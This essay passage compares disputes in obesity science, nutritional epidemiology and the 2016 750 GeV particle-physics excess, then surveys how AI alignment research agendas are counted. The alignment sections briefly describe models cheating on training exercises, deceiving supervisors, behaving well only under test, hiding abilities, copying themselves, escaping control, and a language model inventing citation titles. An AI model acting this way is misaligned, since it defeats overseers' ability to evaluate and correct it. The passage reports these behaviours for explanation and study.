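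Hall's own group had meanwhile confirmed the effect of order in *Diet order affects energy balance in randomized crossover feeding studies* (Sciarrillo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), but suggested a different cause. People who started on the bulky low-fat diet ate about 1,300 grams more food a day than those who started on the ketogenic diet, and their digestive systems may have adapted to the volume. They then kept eating large amounts after switching to the ketogenic food, which was twice as rich in energy. The researchers had left out a break between the diets because breaks make participants more likely to drop out.

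### Why the tests did not end the dispute

The two sides work on the same problem, exchange data and sometimes accept each other's corrections, but they have not agreed on an experiment that could make either side abandon its position. Ludwig and colleagues argue that the body may need weeks or months to adapt to a new diet. They cite a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) in which low-carbohydrate diets raised energy expenditure only in trials lasting at least two and a half weeks. Soto-Mota and colleagues want people to follow each diet for one or two months before researchers measure intake or expenditure, with at least three months between diets. They suggest recruiting participants from the military, residential schools and perhaps prisons.

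In Lakatos's terms, slow adaptation is part of the protective belt around the carbohydrate–insulin model. It is a legitimate defence because it makes a new prediction, that the advantage will appear in longer trials. But such trials are so difficult that the prediction may go untested for years. Faidon Magkos, an obesity researcher in Copenhagen, told sciencenews.dk that there is a "staggering difference" between the funding for drug studies and for lifestyle studies.

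A short trial can rule out a large effect but miss a small one that would matter over a decade. Ordinary obesity develops from a surplus of about 10 to 20 kcal a day, while the 2016 study aimed to detect a difference of 150. Hall calculated that even a difference of 100 kcal a day would take about 100 days to show up in measurements of body fat. Studies of people at home last longer, and they also find small differences. *Ketogenic Diets and Chronic Disease* cites a meta-analysis of 38 trials in which low-carbohydrate diets produced 1.3 kilograms more weight loss than low-fat ones over 6 to 12 months.

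Animal experiments have not helped much. *The carbohydrate-insulin model does not explain the impact of varying dietary macronutrients* reports evidence against the model in mice. Ludwig and colleagues reply with an experiment in which mice ate equal calories for 11 weeks and ended with 24.1 per cent body fat on a high-fat diet, compared with 18.5 per cent on a low-fat one. This counts against the idea that only calories matter, but it is also awkward for anyone who blames carbohydrate, because the more fattening diet was the one high in fat.

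Each side also accuses the other of changing its theory to escape refutation. Hall and colleagues have said proponents of the carbohydrate–insulin model abandoned its original focus on insulin's action in fat cells. Ludwig and colleagues deny this and say the energy-balance model has become too broad to test.

In September 2023 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which is linked to a leading maker of obesity drugs, brought both camps to Copenhagen. The participants did not try to reach a consensus, but they made progress in stating the problem. In the resulting paper, *On the pathogenesis of obesity* (2024), they defined common terms, set out where the models overlap, and agreed that the conservation of energy does not by itself show what causes obesity. *TWO Competing Theories of Why We Get Fat*, published in Unsettled Science, the newsletter Taubes writes with Nina Teicholz, calls it the first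 paper to compare the models as equals.

Direct tests did not reduce the number of models. Other researchers attribute obesity to viruses or to a shortage of protein in the diet, and *Obesogens* attributes it to chemicals that disturb metabolism. In *The protein partitioning model of body composition*, Roy and Roy (2026) still describe energy balance and carbohydrate–insulin as the two leading paradigms, and add their own model based on protein and muscle.

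### What people say they eat

Researchers who study cancer or heart disease cannot keep thousands of people on a ward for twenty years, so they usually run cohort studies, which record what people eat and follow their health. A typical questionnaire, such as the one Hall's group used to screen volunteers, asks how often a person had each of 135 foods and drinks in the past year. Few people can answer accurately, and in a 2003 study of 484 American adults, measurements with doubly labelled water showed that such questionnaires missed about a third of the energy people consumed.

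Suppose a daily serving of some food raises the risk of heart disease by 20 per cent. If only 40 per cent of the variation in people's answers about their diet reflects real differences, and the rest is random error, a study will find an increase of about 8 per cent. Now suppose another food is harmless, but 25 per cent of the people who eat it smoke, compared with 15 per cent of those who do not eat it. If smoking doubles the risk of heart disease, the harmless food will appear to raise it by about 9 per cent. Researchers adjust for smoking, but they cannot adjust perfectly for every habit that goes with a diet, and the remaining error can be as large as the effect they are looking for.

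Schoenfeld and Ioannidis (2013), in *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?*, chose 50 common ingredients from a cookbook and found studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. For 191 of 264 results from individual studies, researchers concluded that the food raised or lowered the risk, but the statistical support was usually weak. Studies that reported harm typically found that the risk more than doubled, and those that reported a benefit typically found that it roughly halved. When meta-analyses combined studies, the typical effect was close to zero. This is good evidence that researchers publish exaggerated results, although some foods could still affect cancer risk even if the average effect is near zero.

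In 2019 the same weakness led to a public dispute over red meat. NutriRECS, a research group, reviewed the evidence and published a guideline in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Its reviews found that people who ate less red and processed meat had slightly lower risks of several diseases. But the group used a rating system that normally treats cohort studies as low-certainty evidence, and its panel made a weak recommendation, backed by 11 of 14 members, that adults continue eating as much of this meat as they already did. Before publication, critics including Walter Willett and Frank Hu of Harvard asked the journal to hold the papers back for further review. They thought the rating system suited drug trials and set a standard that research on long-term diet could rarely meet.

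The two sides largely agreed about the numbers but disagreed about how much evidence justifies advice. Defenders of this kind of research, called nutritional epidemiology, argue that a small change in risk can cause many deaths when millions of people eat the food. They check questionnaires against detailed food diaries and chemical markers in blood, and look for agreement between cohort studies and short trials that measure things like cholesterol. They also point out that researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without a randomised trial. The comparison is limited because heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, whereas the estimated risks from most foods are small enough that confounding could explain them.

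### What nutrition scientists agree on

Nutrition scientists have reached firm conclusions when effects are large or measurements are good. They agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and a lack of vitamin D causes rickets. In 1991, the British Medical Research Council published a trial of folic acid in women who had already had a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect, a serious malformation of the brain or spine. There were 6 affected pregnancies among the women who took folic acid and 21 among a similar number who did not. Many countries now add folic acid to flour.

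Trans fats, which manufacturers made by hardening vegetable oils, are more instructive because they involve a chronic disease. In 1990 Mensink and Katan fed 59 Dutch adults different fats for three weeks each. Trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and lowered HDL cholesterol. Cohort studies found more heart disease among people who ate more trans fat. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration ruled that the main source of these fats was no longer generally recognised as safe. Three weeks on each diet were enough to test the fats because cholesterol responds quickly and most researchers accept that LDL contributes to heart disease. The two camps in the obesity dispute have no comparable short-term measurement that both trust.

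Even the rival camps agree on some practical advice. Ludwig and colleagues note that both models support eating less sugar and refined grain, and that public health officials need not wait for the dispute to be settled.

### Ultra-processed food and the new American guidelines

Much of the newer argument concerns ultra-processed food, industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. In 2019 Hall's group gave 20 adults an ultra-processed and a minimally processed diet for two weeks each, matching the food on offer for calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. Ludwig and colleagues objected that the difference was shrinking and might have vanished after another two weeks. They also attributed the difference to the ultra-processed diet's solid food, which had more calories per gram. Sciarrillo and colleagues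 later found that the order of the diets had not affected the trial's results.

A longer British trial partly addresses the first objection. Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults two diets for eight weeks each, both designed to follow official healthy-eating advice. People lost about 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. So a difference between the diets can last two months, but ultra-processed food did not make people gain weight when the diet was otherwise healthy.

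In November 2025 *The Lancet* published a series of papers by Carlos Monteiro, who developed the most widely used definition of ultra-processed food, and other researchers. They reviewed 104 long-term studies, 92 of which linked ultra-processed food to a higher risk of at least one chronic disease, and called for strong regulation. Critics replied that the category groups wholemeal supermarket bread with soft drinks, and that most of the evidence comes from cohort studies. Having many studies does not resolve the second objection if they all share the same source of error.

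The US government took a side in January 2026, when it published its dietary guidelines for 2025 to 2030. It advised Americans to avoid highly processed food, eat more protein and choose full-fat dairy products, and it listed butter and beef tallow among the options for cooking. It also said that people with certain chronic diseases may benefit from eating less carbohydrate. But it kept the old limit on saturated fat at 10 per cent of calories, which is about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day. Three cups of whole milk contain roughly 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter another 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat or any other food.

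In its December 2024 report, the government's scientific advisory committee had rated the evidence linking ultra-processed food to body fat as limited. It had also recommended that Americans get more of their protein from beans and lentils and less from red meat. The final guidelines went further than the committee on processed food and largely set aside its advice on meat.

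## Particle physics, 2015 to 2016: hundreds of rival explanations in a mature field

In 2015 and 2016, particle theorists wrote about 500 papers on a possible new particle within eight months, and interest collapsed when new data gave no sign of it. The two camps in the obesity dispute, by contrast, never agreed on an experiment that could end it.

Few fields had firmer foundations at the time than particle physics. The Standard Model, which physicists completed in outline in the 1970s, describes the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, found the last particle the model predicted, the Higgs boson.

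### A bump near 750 GeV

Both experiments smash protons together and record what comes out, including pairs of photons. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two photons to calculate the mass of a particle that might have decayed into them. Most pairs come from ordinary processes, and their number falls smoothly as the calculated mass rises. A new particle would add a bump at its mass. The Higgs boson produces one at 125 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV).

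On 15 December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS teams presented their first results from collisions at a higher energy. In *Search for resonances decaying to photon pairs* (2015), ATLAS reported more photon pairs than expected near 750 GeV. Using fits to the data, it attributed about half of the pairs between 700 and 800 GeV to a possible new particle. CMS reported a weaker excess at 760 GeV in *Search for new physics in high mass diphoton events* (2015).

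Physicists measure the strength of an excess in standard deviations, written σ. At 3.6σ, ordinary processes would produce so large an excess at one given mass about once in 6,300 attempts. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only at 5σ, or about one in 3.5 million. But the teams had searched a wide range of masses, and a fluke could have appeared at any of them. If p is the chance of a fluke in one place, the chance of at least one in N separate places is

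1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/6,300 and N = 140, this comes to 0.022, or about one in 45, which corresponds to only 2.0σ. ATLAS's correction for its narrow-particle search had roughly this effect. In practice the places overlap, so physicists often simulate many experiments without a new particle and record the largest excess in each, as *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) explains.

Both teams published fuller analyses in June 2016, ATLAS in *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) and CMS in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016).

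| Analysis | Before correction | After correction | Chance of such a fluke somewhere in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, December, narrow particle | 3.6σ | 2.0σ | 1 in 44 |
| ATLAS, December, wide particle | 3.9σ | 2.3σ | 1 in 93 |
| CMS, December | 2.6σ | under 1.2σ | more than 1 in 9 |
| ATLAS, June | 3.9σ | 2.1σ | 1 in 56 |
| CMS, June, including 2012 data | 3.4σ | 1.6σ | 1 in 18 |

None of these results is impressive alone, but theorists were excited because two detectors had found an excess at the same mass. Once one experiment has picked out a mass, the other needs no correction for searching at other masses. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) therefore multiplies the corrected ATLAS probability by the uncorrected CMS one, and gets about five in a million. The paper also notes that physicists carry out a great many searches. If these multiply the opportunities for a fluke by 10,000,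 there is about a 5 per cent chance that a coincidence this striking will turn up somewhere. The factor of 10,000 is only an illustration, and a factor of 1,000 would give 0.5 per cent. Even the keenest supporters of the excess reportedly put the chance of a new particle at no more than 50 per cent.

### What the explanations had in common

Ten papers appeared within a day of the announcement and about 500 within eight months, according to *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's book. Some theorists proposed a heavier relative of the Higgs boson, and others a composite particle held together by a new force. String theorists offered several explanations of their own, and some papers connected the excess with dark matter. Another paper was titled *The 750 GeV Diphoton Excess May Not Imply a 750 GeV Resonance* (2015).

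These theorists disagreed about what the new particle was, but they had to satisfy the same constraints. They all started from the Standard Model, because the excess was measured against what known processes would produce. They also accepted a theorem that a particle decaying into two photons cannot have a spin (built-in angular momentum) of 1, which ruled out a whole class of candidates from the start.

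Older data provided another constraint. CMS calculated that if the particle formed from gluons, which bind quarks together inside protons, it would have appeared 22% as often at the collider's 2012 energy as at its 2015 energy. CMS had about six times as much data from 2012, so that data should have contained about 1.3 times as many of the new particles, although nobody had noticed them. ATLAS found that its 2012 and 2015 datasets disagreed by 2.2 standard deviations if the particle was narrow and by 1.4 if it was wide. This counted against the narrow version but did not rule it out.

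*Building and testing models with extended Higgs sectors* (2017) notes that a theorist who added one neutral particle to the Standard Model would also need other new fields to explain why the particle decayed into photons but had not shown up in other searches. Physicists from any camp could check whether a proposal met this requirement, because they used the same methods of calculation.

Particle physicists also shared standards of evidence. CMS fixed its rules for selecting photons before looking at the part of the data where a new particle might appear. In January, Kavanagh (2016) tested whether ATLAS had exaggerated the excess by choosing a convenient curve to fit the ordinary photon pairs. Other curves gave a similar significance, so this outside check supported ATLAS's analysis.

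Most importantly, physicists agreed on what would settle the matter. CMS wrote in June that "more data are required to determine the origin of this excess". The collider was already producing those data, and physicists expected results at that summer's conferences.

### The data of August 2016

ATLAS reported on 5 August, in *Search for scalar diphoton resonances* (2016), that the 2016 data contained no significant excess at the mass where the 2015 bump had been. It had collected nearly four times as much data as in 2015. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a 3.4σ signal should have reached about

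3.4 × √3.8 = 6.6σ

in the new data alone. First estimates of a signal tend to be too high, because physicists notice the ones that chance has enlarged, but there was a comfortable margin above 5σ. And since everyone now knew where to look, the new test needed no correction for searching many places.

ATLAS got the figure of 3.4σ by reanalysing its 2015 data with improved software. The original figure was 3.9σ, and most of the drop came from changes to two collisions. The calculated mass for one moved from 757 to 722 GeV, and the other no longer passed the selection. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports that CMS also found no excess near 750 GeV.

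In July 2016 particle physics had hundreds of published explanations for one observation, while British researchers studying heredity in 1904 had two main schools. Yet the physicists agreed on far more, and they settled their question within weeks of getting the relevant data. A large number of rival explanations therefore does not by itself show that a field is immature.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The 500 papers can't be counted as 500 research agendas, because many contained variations on the same few ideas and took weeks or months rather than a career. Theorists also had little to lose by conceding. Someone who had used an extra Higgs boson to explain the excess could drop the explanation and keep working on extra Higgs bosons, whereas Ludwig and Hall would have had to give up much more.

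### How a burst of papers rises and falls

Particle physicists call this kind of rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, examined nine cases with a simple model. The paper is light in tone, but its model makes testable predictions. The model treats the number of papers on a given day as random, with an average that falls as people lose interest and run out of ideas.

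In one version, the average is inversely proportional to the number of days since the announcement. The expected total after T days is then

N = a(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

where a measures the initial interest. If a is 50, there are about 146 papers after 10 days, 259 after 100 and 374 after 1,000. The total keeps growing, but each further hundred or so papers takes ten times as long. In the other version interest falls exponentially, and the total approaches a ceiling C:

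N = C(1 − e^(−BT))

With a ceiling of 300 and B = 0.05, the model gives a total of 118 papers after 10 days and 298 after 100, then almost no more. Backović also let the first version's time scale vary, so each version has two adjustable numbers.

Both versions fitted all nine bursts reasonably well. The exponential version usually matched the whole history better, but the first version forecast better from early data. In five cases the totals followed nearly the same path in the long run, perhaps because a limited number of particle physicists were available to write papers.

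The bursts ended in different ways. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the team revealed an experimental error about 190 days later. A burst about "unparticles", a theoretical idea from 2007, began without anomalous data, and interest in it faded.

A good fit is weak evidence for the model, because many curves that rise quickly and then flatten would look similar. Forecasts are a harder test. From the first 50 days of the 750 GeV burst, Backović predicted 304 papers by 1 September 2016, give or take 34, far below the count of about 500. The two counts may have used different rules, since Backović included only papers that cited the original ATLAS note. He also assumed there would be no important announcement in the meantime, but both teams presented updated analyses in March, which may have revived interest.

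### Was the burst a waste of effort?

Hossenfelder used the episode as an example of what is wrong with the physics profession. Some of the papers received around 300 citations, although the particle they explained did not exist. *Lost in Math?* disputes other parts of the book but agrees that most people would call such behaviour dysfunctional. Backović thought physicists joined these rushes mainly out of scientific interest, but also out of strong ambition, because careers in the field depend heavily on citations.

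The criticism shows a weakness in the argument that competition for credit divides scientists sensibly among approaches. In Kitcher's model only a successful method earns the prize, but in 2016 theorists earned citations before anyone knew whether there was anything to explain. They therefore had a reason to publish quickly even if they doubted the excess.

In defence of the burst, a theoretical paper costs very little compared with a detector that thousands of people work on. If the particle had been real, experimenters could have used the early proposals to decide which other decays to look for. The effort was also small relative to the field. *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (2021) attributes to the excess only a small 2016 peak in the yearly number of papers in phenomenology, the branch of theory closest to experiment. *Building and testing models with extended Higgs sectors* says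 it is debatable whether the work produced new insight into the simplest Higgs extension, but that it was valuable as a rare "real fight" test of that model.

This defence is convincing for the first few dozen papers, which covered the main possibilities. It is much weaker for the last few hundred, which added little, just as a tenth researcher added almost nothing to a crowded method in Kitcher's model.

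### Where no decisive data arrive

Physicists have many reasons to think the Standard Model is incomplete. It does not explain, for instance, why the Higgs boson is so light compared with the highest energies at which the theory should still hold. Proposed solutions include supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, and extra dimensions of space. These are full research agendas, and some have lasted for decades.

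The collider tests these explanations, but a negative result rarely rules one out completely. In June 2016 CMS excluded one kind of graviton, a particle that some theories of extra dimensions predict, up to a mass of 3.8 TeV (3,800 GeV) for the strongest coupling it considered. With the new data it raised the limit to 4.45 TeV. Someone who favours the theory can still suppose that the graviton is heavier or interacts more weakly.

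Years of such results have changed what physicists work on, but no single explanation has prevailed. *Bottoms Up* (2022) counted papers about the Higgs boson and possible extensions of the theory around it. Papers on supersymmetric versions declined sharply, while papers on other models increased more slowly. The share using effective field theory, which describes possible departures from the Standard Model without committing to particular new particles, rose from 3.6 per cent in 2010 to over 23 per cent in 2019. As in macroeconomics, a common method can spread while the underlying question stays open. Gautheron describes a growing divide over supersymmetry between phenomenologists and more mathematical theorists, which suggests that subfields can diverge even in a mature science.

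Dark matter is a harder case. Astronomers infer from its gravity that it makes up most of the matter in the universe, but nobody knows what it consists of. One candidate is a particle perhaps a hundred times as heavy as a proton. Another, the axion, would be far lighter than an electron, and a third is small black holes from the early universe. An experiment designed to find one of these usually provides no evidence about the others. Physicists who favor different candidates share a problem and a large body of theory, but they have no single test that could decide between the candidates.

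Even a clear signal may not settle which explanation is right. In 2009 physicists using data from the Fermi space telescope found more gamma rays than expected from the centre of the Milky Way. Some attribute the excess to dark matter particles destroying one another, others to a large population of faint, rapidly spinning stars. Physicists cannot experiment on the galaxy to measure the background separately, or raise its energy to see whether the signal grows. The 750 GeV excess lasted less than eight months, but astronomers still disagreed about the cause of the gamma-ray excess sixteen years after it was found.

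## AI alignment: how many agendas there are and how they are counted

People who describe AI alignment usually count research agendas. These are much harder to tell apart than papers, which an observer could count when physicists were trying to explain the 750 GeV excess.

Alignment research exists because developers produce a modern AI system's behaviour by training a large network of adjustable numbers on examples and feedback, rather than by writing it line by line. The feedback may reward the wrong thing, such as pleasing the people who grade the model instead of helping them. A model may also learn a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. And once a system is more capable than the people checking its work, they may not notice its mistakes or deceptions. Researchers define alignment in different ways, but much of their work addresses one of these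 difficulties.

### The main families of work

Many researchers try to shape models through training, for example with inoculation prompting. A model that learns to cheat on programming exercises during training may become more likely to misbehave in general. Developers can therefore tell the model during training that they want it to cheat on these exercises, and drop the instruction when they deploy the model. They hope the model will learn to follow an odd instruction rather than to be dishonest.

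Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network. Some build lie detectors, which look for patterns of internal activity that appear when a model states something it believes to be false. Other researchers test models from the outside, using evaluations, or evals. They might check whether an AI agent can obtain its own files, find computing power and copy itself.

Researchers also use AI to supervise AI. In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge who could not work out the answer alone. The method relies on the assumption that true claims are easier to argue convincingly than false ones. Theorists look for mathematical results that would apply to many kinds of system, such as the conditions under which an AI that rewrites itself would keep its original goals. A newer family of agendas studies many interacting agents, for example by using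 game theory to predict how AI systems with different goals will behave towards one another.

Some of these agendas rest on opposite assumptions. The largest is iterative alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model until its outputs improve. Its supporters tend to assume that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will not become skilled deceivers without warning. Researchers who work on control instead suppose that a powerful model is already trying to undermine its developers, and they design procedures that would still get useful work out of it. A funder who doesn't know which assumption is right has good reason to support both agendas.

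### The Shallow reviews

The most detailed public list of agendas is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and leaves out policy and most work on deliberate misuse. The reviewers searched a preprint archive for papers that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or "steerability", and added all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They also went through a year of Twitter posts, as well as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field's discussion happens. They kept about 800 of more than 3,000 candidate links and sorted these into roughly 70 agendas.

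The reviewers called their review shallow because they were not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The review also depends on public information, so it is likely to miss groups that work privately. The reviewers tried to include early and hard-to-describe work, but thought they had mostly captured problems that people could already write papers about. A group that cannot yet state its ideas clearly is therefore also likely to be missing.

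The lists have grown quickly, from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers explained that "we looked harder and the field has grown." They estimated that the field was growing by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360. Researchers may have published more per person, but the wider search probably accounts for most of the increase. The 2025 edition also added sections, including one for work on many interacting agents.

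Readers found errors in the lists. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but neglected alignment ideas, reported that all three outputs in its entry had invented titles, though the links led to real work. A published criticism of the company's approach, listed in the same entry, did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up. The reviewers had used language models to filter and classify links, then checked all the results manually. They have since corrected the entry. Three wrong titles hardly affect a count of agendas, but the reviewers missed them even after asking roughly 60 people to look at drafts.

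Omissions matter more for comparisons between years. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar, appeared on the 2023 list but was missing from the next one until he pointed this out. He had never stopped working on his agenda, but anyone who compared the two lists before the correction to see which agendas had been abandoned would have counted his.

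### From lists of people to lists of methods

The reviewers grouped work into one agenda because it had similar methods or aims, or because of "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", according to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website. Their agendas range from the closely coordinated research on circuits at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to iterative alignment, which they called "leaderless and unselfconscious".

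Under the sociological criterion, a school formed around one person can count as an agenda even if its methods differ little from other groups' methods. Two groups that use the same method for the same purpose could then count twice because they have different leaders. A total based on all these criteria therefore mixes intellectual divisions with social ones.

Earlier lists relied more on the social divisions. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which began the series in 2023, was an attempt to find out who was doing what, and one reader returned to it as a reminder of what different organisations were pursuing. It described existing maps as out of date and the field as having "nearly no ratchet", because people had no common knowledge of which ideas others had abandoned or renamed, or why. Researchers who don't know why an idea failed may try it again, so work may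 not accumulate across groups.

In 2024 many entries were still named after groups, and whole laboratories had their own entries. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form in a network during training, was listed under Timaeus, the organisation best known for it. In 2025 its entry described the research, and Timaeus was one of several names listed. The reviewers remarked that year that the agendas had become "less charisma-based and more about solution type."

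The remark is weak evidence that alignment has stopped being guru-driven, because it appears in a list of changes to the classification, and the reviewers could have made the same change if researchers had gone on working as before. The entries provide somewhat better evidence. Only three agendas name a single researcher: one on self-modifying AI, Byrnes's work on social instincts, and a miscellaneous group on keeping AI systems open to correction. Together they account for 19 listed outputs, or 2.5 per cent of the total outside the company sections, and several of those outputs are by other people. If some agendas are still built around one person, they are probably among the smallest. However, the lists of names are incomplete, and an agenda that names ten researchers can still depend on one of them.

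Changes in the headings show how much the classification depends on judgement. The main division in 2024 was between understanding models and controlling them, but in 2025 it was between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which examines its internals. The reviewers also tried grouping the papers with software but were not satisfied with the results. This is only weak evidence that the agendas lack natural boundaries, because better software might do better.

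### An effective number of agendas

A plain count gives an agenda with two papers the same weight as one with fifty. The effective number of agendas corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the agendas' squared shares of the work:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Ten agendas of equal size give an effective number of 10. If one agenda has 80 per cent of the work and two others have 10 per cent each, the result is

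1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.5

So although this field has three agendas, it is closer to having one.

Arb Research did not calculate an effective number, but its lists contain enough information to do so. Leaving out the sections on individual companies, which mostly repeat work listed elsewhere, there are 74 entries with 772 outputs between them. The outputs are mostly papers and blog posts. The squares of the 74 totals add up to 14,242, so the effective number is

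772² / 14,242 = 41.8

or about 42. The difference between 74 and 42 comes from a few large entries. The biggest four contain 22 per cent of the outputs, while the smallest 25 contain only 13 per cent.

The review also groups its entries under seven headings.

| Heading in the review | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26% |
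| Evals | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

"Safety by construction" covers attempts to build systems that are safe by design, for example by having an AI produce software along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. If each heading counts as one agenda, the effective number is

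772² / 132,440 = 4.5

The same list of alignment work contains about 42 agendas or about 4.5, depending on how finely the work is divided. Both counts are valid. Two ways of reading a network's internal activity, for example, are separate agendas in the first count and a single agenda in the second. Historians can similarly divide British research on heredity in 1904 into two schools or half a dozen lines of research.

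The effective number of agendas can be sensitive to small changes in the categories. The largest entry, "Various Redteams", has 57 outputs and covers attempts to make models misbehave. Its name suggests a mix of work rather than a single agenda. Dividing it into three equal parts would raise the plain count only from 74 to 76, but the effective number from 42 to 49.

Outputs can also appear more than once. A paper by OpenAI researchers on the internal features behind broad misbehaviour is listed under three agendas: emergent misalignment (in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely), the training of a model's character, and the comparison of models before and after training. Some outputs appear twice under the same agenda, so the total of 772 is higher than the number of separate works. Repeats spread across many entries should have little effect on the effective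 number, since it depends on each agenda's share of the total. But they show that the agendas overlap, and the formula does not account for this because it treats each agenda as a separate category.

### Counting people instead of papers

The number of outputs is one measure of an agenda's size, but it favours researchers who publish. The two entries for iterative alignment together list 18 outputs, a little over 2 per cent of the total, yet Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on it, mostly in the teams that refine models at large companies. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for them to be aligned, has six listed outputs and, by Arb Research's estimate, a staff of three.

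The review gives staff estimates for 64 agendas, if iterative alignment counts as one. Many of the estimates are wide ranges, such as 10 to 100. Using the midpoint of each range, or the minimum where there is no upper limit, gives a total of about 2,500 full-time posts and an effective number of agendas of about 17. Iterative alignment accounts for a fifth of the posts. If 1,000 people worked on it instead of 500, the effective number would fall to about eight.

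These figures are rough, and some people probably count towards several agendas, but rounding alone can't explain the gap between 42 and 17. Effort in alignment is spread widely when measured by papers, but much more of it goes into improving the behaviour of current models when measured by people. Companies also need those improvements to sell their models, so competition for customers may influence how the field divides its effort more than any judgement about which methods are promising.

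At the other end, 18 of the 64 agendas have an estimated ten people or fewer. This may be wasteful if their approaches need a critical mass of researchers, as some methods in Kitcher's model do. Mathematical work may need fewer people than experiments on large models, but nobody has measured how much each additional alignment researcher contributes.

### Other catalogues, other counts

Casper and Mindermann (2026) published a newer catalogue, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the subject into four areas and 13 numbered sections. The areas follow the life of an AI system: assessing its risks, developing it, controlling it after release, and preparing society for failures. The 2025 edition had three areas. The contributors made preparing society a separate area because growing numbers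 of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

This catalogue is broader than the Shallow review because it includes misuse such as cyberattacks. It is also coarser, with no separate numbered sections for debate or interpretability. That coarseness suits its purpose of helping governments, companies and funders decide what research to support. A funder can agree that monitoring deployed systems deserves money without choosing among the rival ways of doing it. Casper and Mindermann reported high expert agreement on priorities, but they had designed the document to bring out points of broad consensus. The agreement is real, but it partly results from how they chose and described the priorities.

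Researchers who study the field's publications have used even fewer categories. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: training models on human feedback, testing them for safety, reverse-engineering their internals, and keeping them reliable under unusual or hostile conditions (robustness). Using four areas is convenient because a sample this small can include seven or eight papers from each, but would miss most areas in a list of seventy.

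*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, so it groups work on understanding, aligning and securing highly capable systems into a single class. It puts truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI in another class, partly so that general improvements in reliability do not count as safety. Older safety agendas included robustness. The two studies therefore disagree about whether robustness belongs in the field, and a count of agendas can change depending on what the field includes as well as how it is divided.

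Agendas can also be grouped by the problems they address. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), another page on the Shallow review's website, matches them to 13 problems that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, listed in 2023. An agenda can address several problems, and there are 128 matches in all. Three problems account for 79 of them: goals that go wrong in new situations (29 agendas), highly capable systems that fool their human supervisors (26), and human values that are hard to specify (24). Only one agenda addresses the problem that preventing an AI catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI, and none addresses the problem that a workable plan for preventing one may be too complex for people to understand.

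Many agendas thus seem to be different approaches to a few shared problems, as diversification requires. But the matches are the reviewers' best guesses, and the website describes the list as one view of the field. A researcher who trains models to be more honest and a theorist who studies self-modifying agents might both be listed under "goals that go wrong in new situations" and still disagree about what the problem is.

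## Whether alignment researchers agree on the problem and on what good work is

Researchers can work on the same listed problem but mean different things by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that any definition has to settle what researchers are trying to align, and with what. They describe three common answers, which they call ideals.

Under the ideal of task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers want. OpenAI researchers used the word in roughly this sense in 2022, when they called language models misaligned because the models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Social judiciousness is about whether a system creates or worsens harmful trends in the society that uses it. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems much more capable than people, which might pursue goals of their own and hide them until nobody could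 intervene. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover avoidance, and other researchers then gave it wider meanings.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a source |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside moral or social standard | A video recommender works as designed but polarises its users |
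| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system behaves well only until it can escape control |

### When fewer errors could do harm

The three ideals can conflict. Suppose developers train a model to hallucinate less. Its users get more reliable answers and spread less misinformation, so the model improves by the first two ideals. But the same training may also help the model understand its own situation more accurately, including whether someone is testing it. If the model has goals its developers would reject, it could use this knowledge to behave well during tests or hide its abilities. Someone worried about takeover might therefore oppose the change unless developers also added specific safeguards.

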